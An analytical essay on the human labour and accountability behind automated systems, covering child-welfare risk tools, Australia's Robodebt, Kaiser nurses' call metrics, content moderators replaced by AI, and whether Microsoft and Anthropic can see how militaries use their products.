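Case files offer some corroboration that a system's scores can differ from caseworkers' judgements. *How to train a bad algorithmic caseworker* (2022) compared scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a questionnaire that more than 30 US states have adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores often did not match what the caseworkers had written about a family's risk. The comparison doesn't show whether the scores or the notes were more accurate.

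*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on two years of fieldwork at a child welfare agency, describes "repair work", the extra labour caseworkers did when a tool disrupted a decision or an office routine. A simple tool built around children's trauma did help staff and led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

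These studies describe tools as they were several years ago. Oregon dropped its predictive programme in June 2022, after Los Angeles County and Illinois had dropped theirs. Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 survey in which 11 states were using predictive analytics in child welfare and 26 had considered it. CANS remains in wide use. Allegheny kept its tool but rebuilt it. Since late 2018 the tool has predicted only removal from home, and the latest version that Rittenhouse and colleagues described in 2026 was the third, from July 2019. According to *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), researchers increasingly want agencies to move from predicting risk to using tools that help staff build on a family's strengths.

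### Robodebt

The Allegheny screeners could override a bad score. Under Robodebt, Australia's income-averaging scheme, many people received debts that no officer had checked. The Department of Human Services compared the annual income in tax records with the earnings people had reported every fortnight while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

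Suppose a single person earned A$1,200 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other half. Under the 2016 rules, the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254 a fortnight, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. This person earned nothing while on benefits, so the full payment was correct and the debt should be zero.

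Now suppose the tax record shows only a yearly total of A$15,600. The software divides this by 26 and records earnings of A$600 for every fortnight, including the 13 without work. Earnings of A$600 would reduce the benefit by A$75 for the first band and A$207.60 for the second, or A$282.60 in all. Over those 13 fortnights, the software produces a debt of A$3,673.80 that the person does not owe.

Casual and seasonal workers were especially exposed to errors, because averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady. Compliance officers had previously checked such mismatches by hand and could ask an employer for payslips. The automated scheme sent as many as 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases officers had handled in a year, and left people to find payslips that were sometimes several years old. In 2021 a Federal Court judge said the scheme had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion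 from some 433,000 people.

Some staff saw early that the system was raising debts people did not owe. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, reported this inside the department in early 2017 and wrote to its most senior official, Kathryn Campbell. The system could, for example, count the same job twice when an employer's name appeared differently in two records. Taylor also reported that officers no longer made the checks that would have caught such errors. Other staff objected through their union or spoke anonymously to the Guardian.

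Managers passed Taylor's concerns to the people responsible for the scheme, but the department publicly defended its method and kept averaging until November 2019. It stopped only when it was about to lose a court case brought by Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts.

### What the power to compel evidence adds

A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, began work on Robodebt in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It held public hearings from October 2022 to March 2023 and, in its report that July, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Taylor gave evidence, as did the officials and ministers above her.

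Taylor could testify that averaging produced false debts, but she could not have known what the government's lawyers had said about it. The commission obtained their advice. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft, which officials never asked it to finalise. Taylor's warning alone might have looked like a complaint about a few processing errors, but these documents showed that it was one of several signs that the scheme had no proper legal basis.

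Under Australian law, a royal commission can summon witnesses and demand documents, and people who refuse without a reasonable excuse commit an offence. Witnesses generally must answer even if the answer might incriminate them, but a court cannot use their answers against them, except in a case about false evidence or another offence against the commission. The law also forbids employers from punishing people for testifying.

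Voluntary accounts often come from the people who objected. An inquiry that can compel testimony can also call the managers who received the objections, then show both the same email and question them about it. Compulsion can also help a willing witness, who is answering a summons rather than breaking a confidence. By contrast, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation of the scheme relied largely on what the departments chose to provide, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office.

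Taylor's evidence became public only about six years after her warning, more than three years after averaging had stopped. By then the courts had approved a settlement for the victims. The commission could establish who had known what, but it was too late to prevent any of the false debts. The delay also weakened the evidence, since several senior witnesses said they could not remember important meetings or messages, and a summons cannot fix that. An inquiry also depends on someone setting it up. The government that had run Robodebt did not, and the commission came only after that government lost the 2022 election.

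### Nurses and the 15-minute call

The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) reports interviews with seven current and former nurses on the advice lines of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider. They said managers routinely criticise nurses or call them into meetings when calls run past 15 minutes, and that call time affects their monthly performance scores.

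Timing a call requires no AI, but the nurses also described software designed to predict each day whether they are being unproductive, and an AI tool that rated their empathy and tone of voice. Kaiser began testing the tone tool in summer 2024. Nurses petitioned against it, and the test ended that November, though managers told the union it might return.

One nurse described a call with an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to stay and comfort her but held back, fearing a lower score. Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse since 2010 at Kaiser's Vallejo centre, stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until the police arrived, knowing the call would distort her average for weeks. Pa Vue, who has represented colleagues in performance meetings, said nurses also received lower scores for following their professional opinion over the software's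 recommendations. If so, nurses are formally free to override the software but are penalised for doing so, much as some Allegheny screeners believed they were.

Kaiser denies the central claim, and a spokesperson said that the company doesn't judge staff by their average call length or enforce limits on call time, and that people review and oversee its tools. The company declined to answer questions about the tone tool or to share a list of its AI systems. The two sides might be describing similar things in different words, if the scores include some other measure of efficiency. Otherwise one of them is wrong, and the monthly score sheets and notes from performance meetings should show which.

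The nurses have something to gain from the story. It appeared as their union, which represents 25,000 Kaiser nurses, was starting contract talks in which AI was likely to be an issue, and Sanchez and Vue have both acted as union representatives. But they did not accuse Kaiser of everything they could have. Sanchez said she had not seen anyone fired over long calls. Kaiser was criticised in 2002 for paying bonuses for short calls to call-centre workers who were not nurses, and the nurses said they had not encountered such bonuses.

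The evidence is weakest on harm to patients. The nurses' contact with a patient ends when the call does, so they cannot say what happened next. The Markup reports that a 2024 records request to California's managed care regulator turned up no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. This is only mildly reassuring, because a caller who got too little advice may never find out.

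## Moderators and the human work behind automated systems

Like Kaiser's nurses, content moderators are scored on their performance. Social media companies also train software on moderators' decisions. Isabella Plunkett reviewed Facebook posts in Dublin for the contractor Covalen. In 2021 she told an Irish parliamentary committee that her job was to "train the algorithm", according to RTÉ's *Facebook content moderator speaks about mental health impact of her job*. Five years later, Meta, which owns Facebook, is handing much of that job to AI.

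### How the work is divided

In a moderation pipeline, software compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images and videos that the company has already banned, and blocks any match. New material goes to a classifier, a model trained on past decisions that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The company sets thresholds for acting on these estimates. It might remove every post that scores 95% or more, leave up every post below 60%, and send the rest to a queue for moderators. Users' reports and appeals add to the queue.

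The company can shorten the queue by improving the classifier or by moving a threshold. Lowering the upper threshold makes the software remove more acceptable posts, while raising the lower one leaves more harmful posts up without anyone looking at them.

A moderator decides whether a queued post stays up and records any rule it breaks. In a 2019 article for The Verge, Casey Newton described how one contractor scored this work by Facebook moderators in Phoenix, Arizona. They handled up to 400 posts a day, spending under 30 seconds on each. Every week, auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions, and the moderator was supposed to have made the same decision as the auditors 95% of the time. Removing the right post for the wrong reason counted as an error.

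With a sample of 50, that target allows two disagreements. A moderator who agrees with the auditors 95% of the time in the long run would miss the target in about 46% of weeks by chance alone.

The score measures agreement with the auditors, who may be wrong. Moderators who think the auditors misread a rule can protect their jobs by giving the answer the auditors expect, and that answer then becomes training data. Milagros Miceli and colleagues saw something similar in 2020 at data-labelling companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, where workers applied the client's categories whatever their own opinions. The finished labels show only agreement, so the workers may be the only people who can report their doubts.

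### What Facebook's contractors described

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi in 2019. Sama dismissed him after he helped colleagues organise for better pay and conditions. Time magazine published his account in February 2022 and reported that moderators in Nairobi had a target of about 50 seconds per item. Motaung sued Meta and Sama that May. Sama denied wrongdoing. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024.

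Foxglove (2025), a British campaign group that supports the moderators' lawsuits, told a UK parliamentary committee that the Nairobi workforce was 260 people for a region of about 500 million. The 500 million includes people who don't use Facebook, and the ratio doesn't show which languages the moderators could read. The office closed in early 2023. Foxglove links the closure to an attempt to form a union, while Sama said it was leaving content moderation to focus on other work. In a related case, a Kenyan psychiatrist assessed 144 of the moderators and diagnosed severe post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, though people who join a lawsuit may be worse affected than those who don't.

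Plunkett described a clear difference between documented and actual use. She said managers had told moderators to spend no more than two hours a day on child abuse and self-harm content, but that some colleagues worked in those queues all day. Facebook told RTÉ that reviewers could take breaks whenever they needed, with no time limit, but its reply did not address how long they spent in each queue.

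She reviewed about 100 cases a day, according to Newser. In an eight-hour day, that allows almost five minutes per case, far more than moderators had in Phoenix or Nairobi. Workloads evidently varied by site and queue, so none of these figures represents moderation in general.

### Warnings as AI takes over

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would cut hundreds of moderators in London. One of them said, "If you speak to most moderators, we wouldn't let our children on the app" (Carroll, 2025). Others told The Independent that no automated system was "ready" to do their job.

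Lynda Ouazar, who left TikTok after three years, speaks under her own name. She began as a moderator and later checked the decisions of moderators at outside agencies, Sky News reported, so she has seen the scoring both as a moderator and as a checker. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), she describes moderators as protecting the public from what the software misses. She and four former colleagues are suing TikTok over alleged bullying and union-busting. The title of HR Grapevine's *'Monitored by AI all day'* (2026) comes from the former staff's description of the job. TikTok's policy director, Ali Law, wrote to MPs that the cuts were "solely designed to improve the speed and efficacy" of moderation, DIGIT reported.

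Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderators and more on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that these models had already replaced half of all human review requests. For some types of content, Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests by the end of the year.

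Employees who spoke to the Guardian that November called the result "a mess". According to Harrison Dupré's (2026) summary in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said that some teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI often removes acceptable posts because it misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when acting on violating content, and found 10% more violations.

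Both accounts could be true. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged in 2018 that the company's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Suppose they get 10% wrong in every language, while the AI gets 8% wrong in larger languages, which account for nine-tenths of posts, and 15% wrong in smaller ones. The AI's overall error rate is then 8.7%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes than the human reviewers, but users of the smaller languages are worse off than before. Meta expects the opposite. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the new models are supposed to cover more languages and handle satire better. Error rates for each language and an explanation of who decided what counted as a mistake would settle the matter.

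Some of the people losing their jobs trained the AI that is replacing them. About 720 jobs at Covalen were at risk by May 2026, after an announcement by Meta, according to RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin*. The Journal reports that Covalen's staff include annotators, who teach AI models how to respond to disturbing or illegal requests. In *Former Meta trainer warns AI content moderation will not keep children safe*, Burne (2026) reports one former trainer's view that human reviewers remain essential as Meta moves towards AI.

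Annotation extends well beyond social media. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* (Rojas, 2025) describes people sorting and labelling thousands of crime scene photographs so that a model can learn to write autopsy reports.

Moderators and annotators have an interest in saying that AI cannot replace them. They are also among the few people outside management who see its mistakes every day. Their examples are good evidence that particular errors happen, but they can't show whether the new systems make more errors overall than people did.

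### What the EU's reports can check

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year, including staff numbers by official EU language and, according to the European Commission, the error rate of their automated tools. The first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Researchers can use these reports to test some of the moderators' claims much better than others.

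| What moderators and staff say | What the DSA figures can test |
|---|---|
| Companies are cutting human moderators | Yes, within the EU |
| Some languages have no dedicated moderators | Yes, but only for official EU languages |
| Software removes acceptable posts | Partly, from companies' own error rates and from appeals |
| Harmful posts stay up unnoticed | No |
| Quotas leave seconds per post | No |
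| Moderators choose the label an auditor expects | No |

TikTok's figures support the first claim. The company had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024) and 3,738 two years later (Drecksler, 2026), though it added 64 in the latest six months.

Kroet also found that TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Irish or Maltese. The company said it covered at least one official language of every member state, which was accurate because English is an official language in both Ireland and Malta. The DSA figures don't show moderation coverage for the languages of East Africa, where the complaints about coverage were more serious.

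The share of removals that software makes alone is harder to interpret, because it can rise when moderators remove less. It reached 94.1% in TikTok's EU report for the first half of 2026. Suppose software removes 90 posts and moderators remove 10. If the company halves its moderators and they find only five, the automated share rises from 90% to almost 95%, although the software has caught nothing new. Fewer removals by moderators are unlikely to fully explain TikTok's share, because the company's total removals have grown. TikTok (2026) told UK MPs in a letter that it removed 153 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2024, and Elton reports more than 188 million for the second quarter of 2026.

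TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. This figure measures precision, the share of removed posts that did break the rules. The moderators' warnings are mostly about recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system finds. If 500 of 10,000 posts break the rules and the software removes 400 posts, 390 of them correctly, its precision is 97.5%, but its recall is only 78% and 110 rule-breaking posts stay up. To measure recall, a company has to check a random sample of the posts it left up.

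Appeals provide a partial check on wrongful removals. Users across all platforms in the EU filed 165 million appeals in the DSA's first two years, and 30% succeeded, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. This does not refute TikTok's 97.6% figure, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case, as with UnitedHealth's denials, and because the 30% also covers human moderators' decisions.

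The EU also keeps a public database of individual moderation decisions, but *Trading nuance for scale* points out that platforms don't have to record the language of the post. The new report format partly fills that gap. According to Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, it requires a breakdown of automated actions by language.

The figures are almost useless for assessing quotas. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and about 6.1 million of those removals were not fully automated. If its moderators made all 6.1 million, each removed about 13 posts per working day. That number is low partly because it excludes posts that moderators reviewed and left up. The DSA does not require a count of those posts or a record of the time spent on reviews, so without the company's logs, outsiders have to rely on moderators' accounts of the pace of the work.

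### The dispute over Just Walk Out

There is no equivalent of the DSA reports for shops. Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to work out what customers have taken, and charges them after they leave, without a checkout. In April 2024, as Amazon was removing the system from its larger US supermarkets, the technology news site The Information reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with an internal target of 50. More than 1,000 people in India reviewed sales and labelled video to train the system, according to the report, which relied on a person who had worked on the technology.

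Other outlets turned this into a story about workers in India watching shoppers live and adding up their bills. Amazon called that untrue and said the reviewers mainly labeled real and computer-generated shopping footage to improve the model. It said they checked only a "small minority" of visits, when the system could not determine a purchase with confidence.

Amazon's denial is stronger against the retellings than against the original report. A worker who reviews a recording after the customer has left isn't watching live, but still helps to produce the bill. Amazon and The Information may also have described different periods, since The Information's figure was for 2022 and Amazon answered in the present tense in 2024. They may have defined "review" differently, too. A worker who labels a recording for training might also correct the receipt, and Amazon could count that work as annotation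 while the source counted it as a review.

Amazon did not publish its own rate, and the reviewers have not given public accounts that could settle the question. The report therefore rests mostly on one unnamed source with apparent access to internal figures, and 70% is best treated as a serious but unconfirmed claim. The yearly share of receipts that a person checked or changed before Amazon charged the customer would resolve it, and Amazon almost certainly has that number.

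### Why so few of these workers speak

Outsourcing separates the people who see the problem from the company that can fix it. Fionnuala Ní Bhrógáin of Ireland's Communications Workers' Union told the 2021 committee that when moderators complained to the contractor, it pointed to the client's requirements, and when they went to the client, it told them, correctly, that they weren't its employees. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) makes the related point that using contractors has let technology companies deny responsibility for harsh performance targets.

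Contractors also depend on a few large clients, and a client can end a contract without dismissing anyone itself. Telus, which moderated Meta's content in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers in 2025 and cited the loss of its Meta contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of those workers had already started legal action over pay. A minority union alleges retaliation, but the main unions had agreed to the redundancy package, and the court has yet to decide.

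Moderators also sign secrecy agreements. Foxglove says these forbid them to discuss their work even with their families, and that many learned which company they would work for only when they started. Plunkett told the Irish committee that she was not sure what her agreement allowed her to say. Foxglove's co-founder Cori Crider said that workers struggled to get copies, a claim Covalen called "completely inaccurate and untrue". Crider also suspected that the agreements were a "paper tiger" and restricted less than workers feared. If so, they still deter workers from speaking, since someone on a contractor's wages is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out what the agreement restricts. It is also unclear how far the law protects contractors who speak.

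Testifying to a parliament does not remove the risk. The transcript published by the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2021), shows the committee's chair warning witnesses that, because they were appearing remotely, they might not have the same immunity from lawsuits as people in the building. In Germany, Foxglove says, Meta and Telus sacked a moderator who had given evidence to parliamentarians about working conditions. Unsurprisingly, many witnesses hide their identity. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) uses the pseudonym Wabe for one such moderator.

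Parliaments can also fail to hear from moderators. After the London cuts, the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, and other signatories asked the House of Commons technology committee to hear union representatives on human moderation. When the committee questioned the platforms in March 2026, the witnesses were four executives from X, TikTok, Meta and Google (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). TikTok's representative, Law, said he was not "a trust and safety professional". Asked whether TikTok had more or less misinformation than a year before, he promised to check. TikTok answered in April that it had removed 2.8 million misinformation videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. The increase could mean better detection, more misinformation or both.

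## Uses that the supplier cannot see

Unlike TikTok, which runs the moderation software it builds, a company that sells AI or cloud computing to an army often can't look up how its product is used. Its usage policy may forbid mass surveillance or violence, but the policy only states what is allowed, and the customer's staff may be the only people who know the actual use.

### How a supplier loses sight of its product

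When people use a chatbot on its maker's website, the maker's systems handle every request, so the company can scan for signs of misuse, keep records and close accounts. It sees much less of how its AI is used when it sells to large organisations, particularly armed forces.

Some suppliers sell through an integrator, a company that builds other firms' technology into a larger product. Palantir, an American software company, offers Anthropic's AI model Claude inside its own security products, including the US military's Maven Smart System. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to generate targets, rank them and match weapons to them. Even if Anthropic could read every request to Claude, it would see only part of that process and would not see what officers did with the result.

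Other customers run the software on their own machines. In a statement about Israel and Gaza, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its products on their own servers. It could not see the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud either, because other companies supply it.

Armed forces do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which are cut off from the public internet. Records of use stay on those networks, and only people with a security clearance may see them. A supplier's employee with a clearance may learn what the customer is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager who lacks one. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promises staff in some countries clearer guidance on handling such clearances.

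Suppliers also promise not to read what customers store. Microsoft can measure how much storage a customer uses on its Azure cloud platform and which services the customer pays for, but under its privacy commitments it does not open the files to investigate alleged misuse. This is reasonable because hospitals and banks also use commercial clouds, and they would not trust a company that searched their files after every accusation.

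A supplier can enforce its usage policy only against breaches it learns about. Training a model to refuse certain requests helps, since the refusals still work on a classified network. But refusals depend on what the request contains, and a request to count the vehicles in a satellite image looks the same whether the user is planning flood relief or an air strike. The supplier would learn of a breach like that only if the customer reported itself or an insider spoke up.

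### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. In early 2025, after press reports and protests by its employees, it reviewed whether the military had used these products to harm people in Gaza, and hired an outside firm to help. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. On 15 May, Microsoft announced that it had found "no evidence to date" of such harm, and no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Fortune reported that Microsoft did not answer when asked whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military.

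Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft employee who helps organise the protest group No Azure for Apartheid, said in eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* (2025) that the company contradicted itself by denying any harm while admitting that it lacked insight into how customers used its technology. Microsoft had said it found "no evidence" of harm, which is not a denial. But the value of that finding depends on how likely the review was to detect a breach.

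Suppose an outsider thought there was a 50% chance of a breach, and the review had a 20% chance of detecting a real one. If the review found nothing, the outsider should still put the probability of a breach at 44%. If the review had a 90% chance of detecting a real breach, that figure would drop to 9%. Microsoft has not estimated its review's chance of detecting a breach, but it had said that it could not see large parts of the ministry's computing.

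On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and leaked Microsoft documents.

The documents suggested that the Israeli military held 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025. The reporters equated this to roughly 200 million hours of audio. That conversion assumes every file is a sound recording at about 128 kilobits per second, but a storage meter measures only volume and can't distinguish audio from drone video. The reporters also could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

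Only the intelligence officers explained what the data was for. They said Unit 8200 had previously been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and with Azure it could store those of millions of people. Three sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". No customer would declare that purpose to a supplier. Other sources defended the project, and several insisted that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

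Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. After publication, the IDF denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. By then, senior executives were worried that some employees in Israel had concealed information during the first review, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting" and had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated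 its terms of service.

The investigators had read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but not the ministry's files. Their evidence is therefore much more relevant to some of the insiders' claims than to others.

| Claim in the August report | Who supplied it | What Microsoft could check |
|---|---|---|
| The Israeli military stored large amounts of data in the Netherlands | Leaked Microsoft documents | Its own storage records, which showed use of Azure there |
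| The data included millions of civilians' calls | Intelligence sources | Correspondence about the project, but not the recordings |
| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes | Three intelligence sources | Probably nothing |
| Microsoft managers in Israel could tell what the data was | An intelligence source | Staff interviews, emails and messages |

Smith did not say which parts of the report remained unconfirmed. He thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access because of its privacy commitments.

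Those commitments explain only part of the failure in May. The evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own business records, and the leaked documents were also its own. Some dated from 2022 and 2023, and one described daily contact between its engineers and Unit 8200. Either the first reviewers did not know which records mattered, or the people who knew did not tell them. Employees who work with a customer every day can see things that people at headquarters can't, even without opening any files.

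Microsoft seems to have looked into that possibility. Alon Haimovich, who ran its Israeli sales office, left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, and the company put the office under Microsoft France, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that sources told the press the investigators had asked whether local staff fully informed the leadership about the military's use of Azure. Microsoft has published no finding that anyone hid anything. The Decoder noted that the summary released in June did not mention the departures.

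The inquiry closed with that summary, which left the factual findings unchanged. Microsoft had already added a section to its staff reporting portal for concerns about how its technology is developed and deployed, and it now promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that outside journalism and legal review prompted Microsoft to act, rather than internal criticism or whistleblowing. This somewhat understates the insiders' role, since some of the journalists' sources worked inside Microsoft and employees' concerns had helped to bring about the first review.

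The August report gained further support in October 2026, when The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described filings in the US prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, had given the FBI six recordings of his calls. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities could not reach the originals because, in September 2025, Microsoft had blocked the cloud service that held them. If the outlet has described the filings correctly, Israeli agencies did store intercepted calls with Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. But the filings concern one man's calls, so they don't show how many other people's calls were stored there.

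Microsoft's enforcement was also limited because the ministry could move the data to a competing cloud, which better detection would not prevent. Microsoft's summary refers to press reports that the ministry planned to do this. If it did, Microsoft stopped supplying the surveillance but lost the storage figures that had helped to confirm it.

### Claude and the raid on Caracas

Anthropic had fewer records to work from, at least in public. In January 2026 US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that they had used Claude. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military used it during the operation itself, not just in the planning. Axios could not establish what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

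Claude's role matters because Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using its models to develop weapons or facilitate violence, according to Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel died in the raid. Fortune (2026) judged that any direct involvement in gunfire would probably have broken the rules. It is harder to say whether summarising intelligence reports the day before would have broken them. Anthropic has also granted some government customers exceptions to the policy since 2024, so an outsider may not know from the public text which rules applied.

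Accounts of what Anthropic did next conflict. A senior administration official told Axios that the company had asked whether the military used its software in the raid. The Journal's sources said an Anthropic employee had asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used Claude. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon. It also denied discussing them with Palantir or other partners, beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

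*The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) gives another version of the denial, in which Anthropic said the conversation with Palantir was about "Usage Policy questions", which are not strictly technical matters. But the phrase would also fit Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon about its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the centre may have attached it to the wrong conversation.

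The accounts could both be true if one employee asked a contact an informal question and Anthropic did not regard that as a company inquiry. Their messages would show whether this happened. Without them, the public has only the word of unnamed sources and of a company protecting a valuable contract. The official had an interest as well, because the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to loosen its terms.

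It is uncertain even how Claude reached the operation. The NYU centre describes Palantir as the provider, but Axios found it unclear whether the Palantir partnership was involved.

Anthropic said publicly that any use of Claude "is required to comply with our Usage Policies", which would be true even if the military had broken those policies. An unnamed source went further, telling Fox News Digital, in a report carried by the radio station WFMD, that Anthropic had visibility into both classified and unclassified usage and was confident that all of it followed the policy. The source did not explain whether "visibility" meant reading requests, counting them or receiving assurances from partners. Only reading requests would reveal much about Claude's role, and even then Anthropic might not know which operation a request concerned.

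### "A human makes the final decision"

Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much weaker claim about what the company could see. In a Bloomberg interview reported by The Next Web on 10 June 2026, he discussed the US campaign against Iran, including a strike that killed children at a school in Minab. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, adding that Anthropic did not have access. But he maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because he thought the military had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision".

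The February source and Amodei may both have been right. They were speaking about different operations, and between the two statements the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which may have reduced whatever access the company had. "Visibility" might also mean knowing how heavily the military used Claude without knowing why. If the statements do conflict, Amodei's deserves more weight because he spoke on the record and admitted something awkward for a company that promises to enforce a policy. However, ignorance can also be convenient for a supplier whose product may have contributed to deaths.

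The Next Web objects that Amodei cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how it used Claude, but that doesn't follow. If Maven cannot fire a weapon and military procedure requires an officer to approve each strike, then a person made the final decision whatever Claude contributed. Amodei could have inferred that from the system's design and the contract without seeing a single request, and his "I think" suggests that he did.

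But the inference establishes very little, because a human can make the decision with only nominal review. B., the Israeli officer, spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. To tell whether review in the Iran campaign was more than nominal, Anthropic would need to know how long officers spent on each target, how often they rejected one and whether they looked at the underlying intelligence. By Amodei's account, Anthropic doesn't have that information.

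US Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day. As with the Israeli figures, these rates prove little without the number of reviewers. Still, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, has warned that adding Claude could dilute human judgement. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a Stanford workshop. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, fears that human decisions could become a "rubber stamp".

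The principle is also narrower than the policy. A rule against facilitating violence concerns what Claude's output helped people do, so an officer's signature on the strike order doesn't show that the rule was followed. A supplier in Anthropic's position can fairly state that its terms require a human decision, that the system's design provides for one, and that it knows of no breach. But it cannot show that the customer obeyed the whole policy.

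### The case against supplier scrutiny

The Pentagon says suppliers should not be checking how their AI is used, and wants them to permit any lawful use. The argument for this is that elected governments, courts and military lawyers already decide what is acceptable in war, and an unelected company should not add its own veto. Secrecy is another reason, because any outsider who learns the details of an operation might leak them.

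Armed forces also need to know that a tool will keep working. The administration official told Axios that Anthropic's alleged question caused concern because it implied the company "might not approve". He said the Pentagon would have to reconsider its partnership with any company that endangered troops in the field.

Israeli critics of Microsoft made a similar case. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* warned that the cut-off could harm national security, because the stored calls help the army detect planned attacks. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* saw the cut-off as a sign that the country's security infrastructure was vulnerable to a supplier's decisions. The al-Muhtadi case suggests that the cut-off did cause harm, although the court had not ruled the recordings inadmissible by mid-October. Analysts writing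 for Lawfare observed that technology companies now have practical power to regulate state surveillance, and that this power brings responsibilities.

These arguments are stronger against letting a supplier switch off a service than against letting it learn what happened. Someone with a clearance could examine a finished operation without delaying it or warning the enemy. The military would probably reply that a supplier that learns how its service was used will then refuse to provide it. The Microsoft case supports this, since the company disabled services seven weeks after the Guardian's report. But under a rule permitting any lawful use, someone still has to find out what the use was. The rule leaves that to the military's own investigators, who can get the logs but work for the organisation under investigation.

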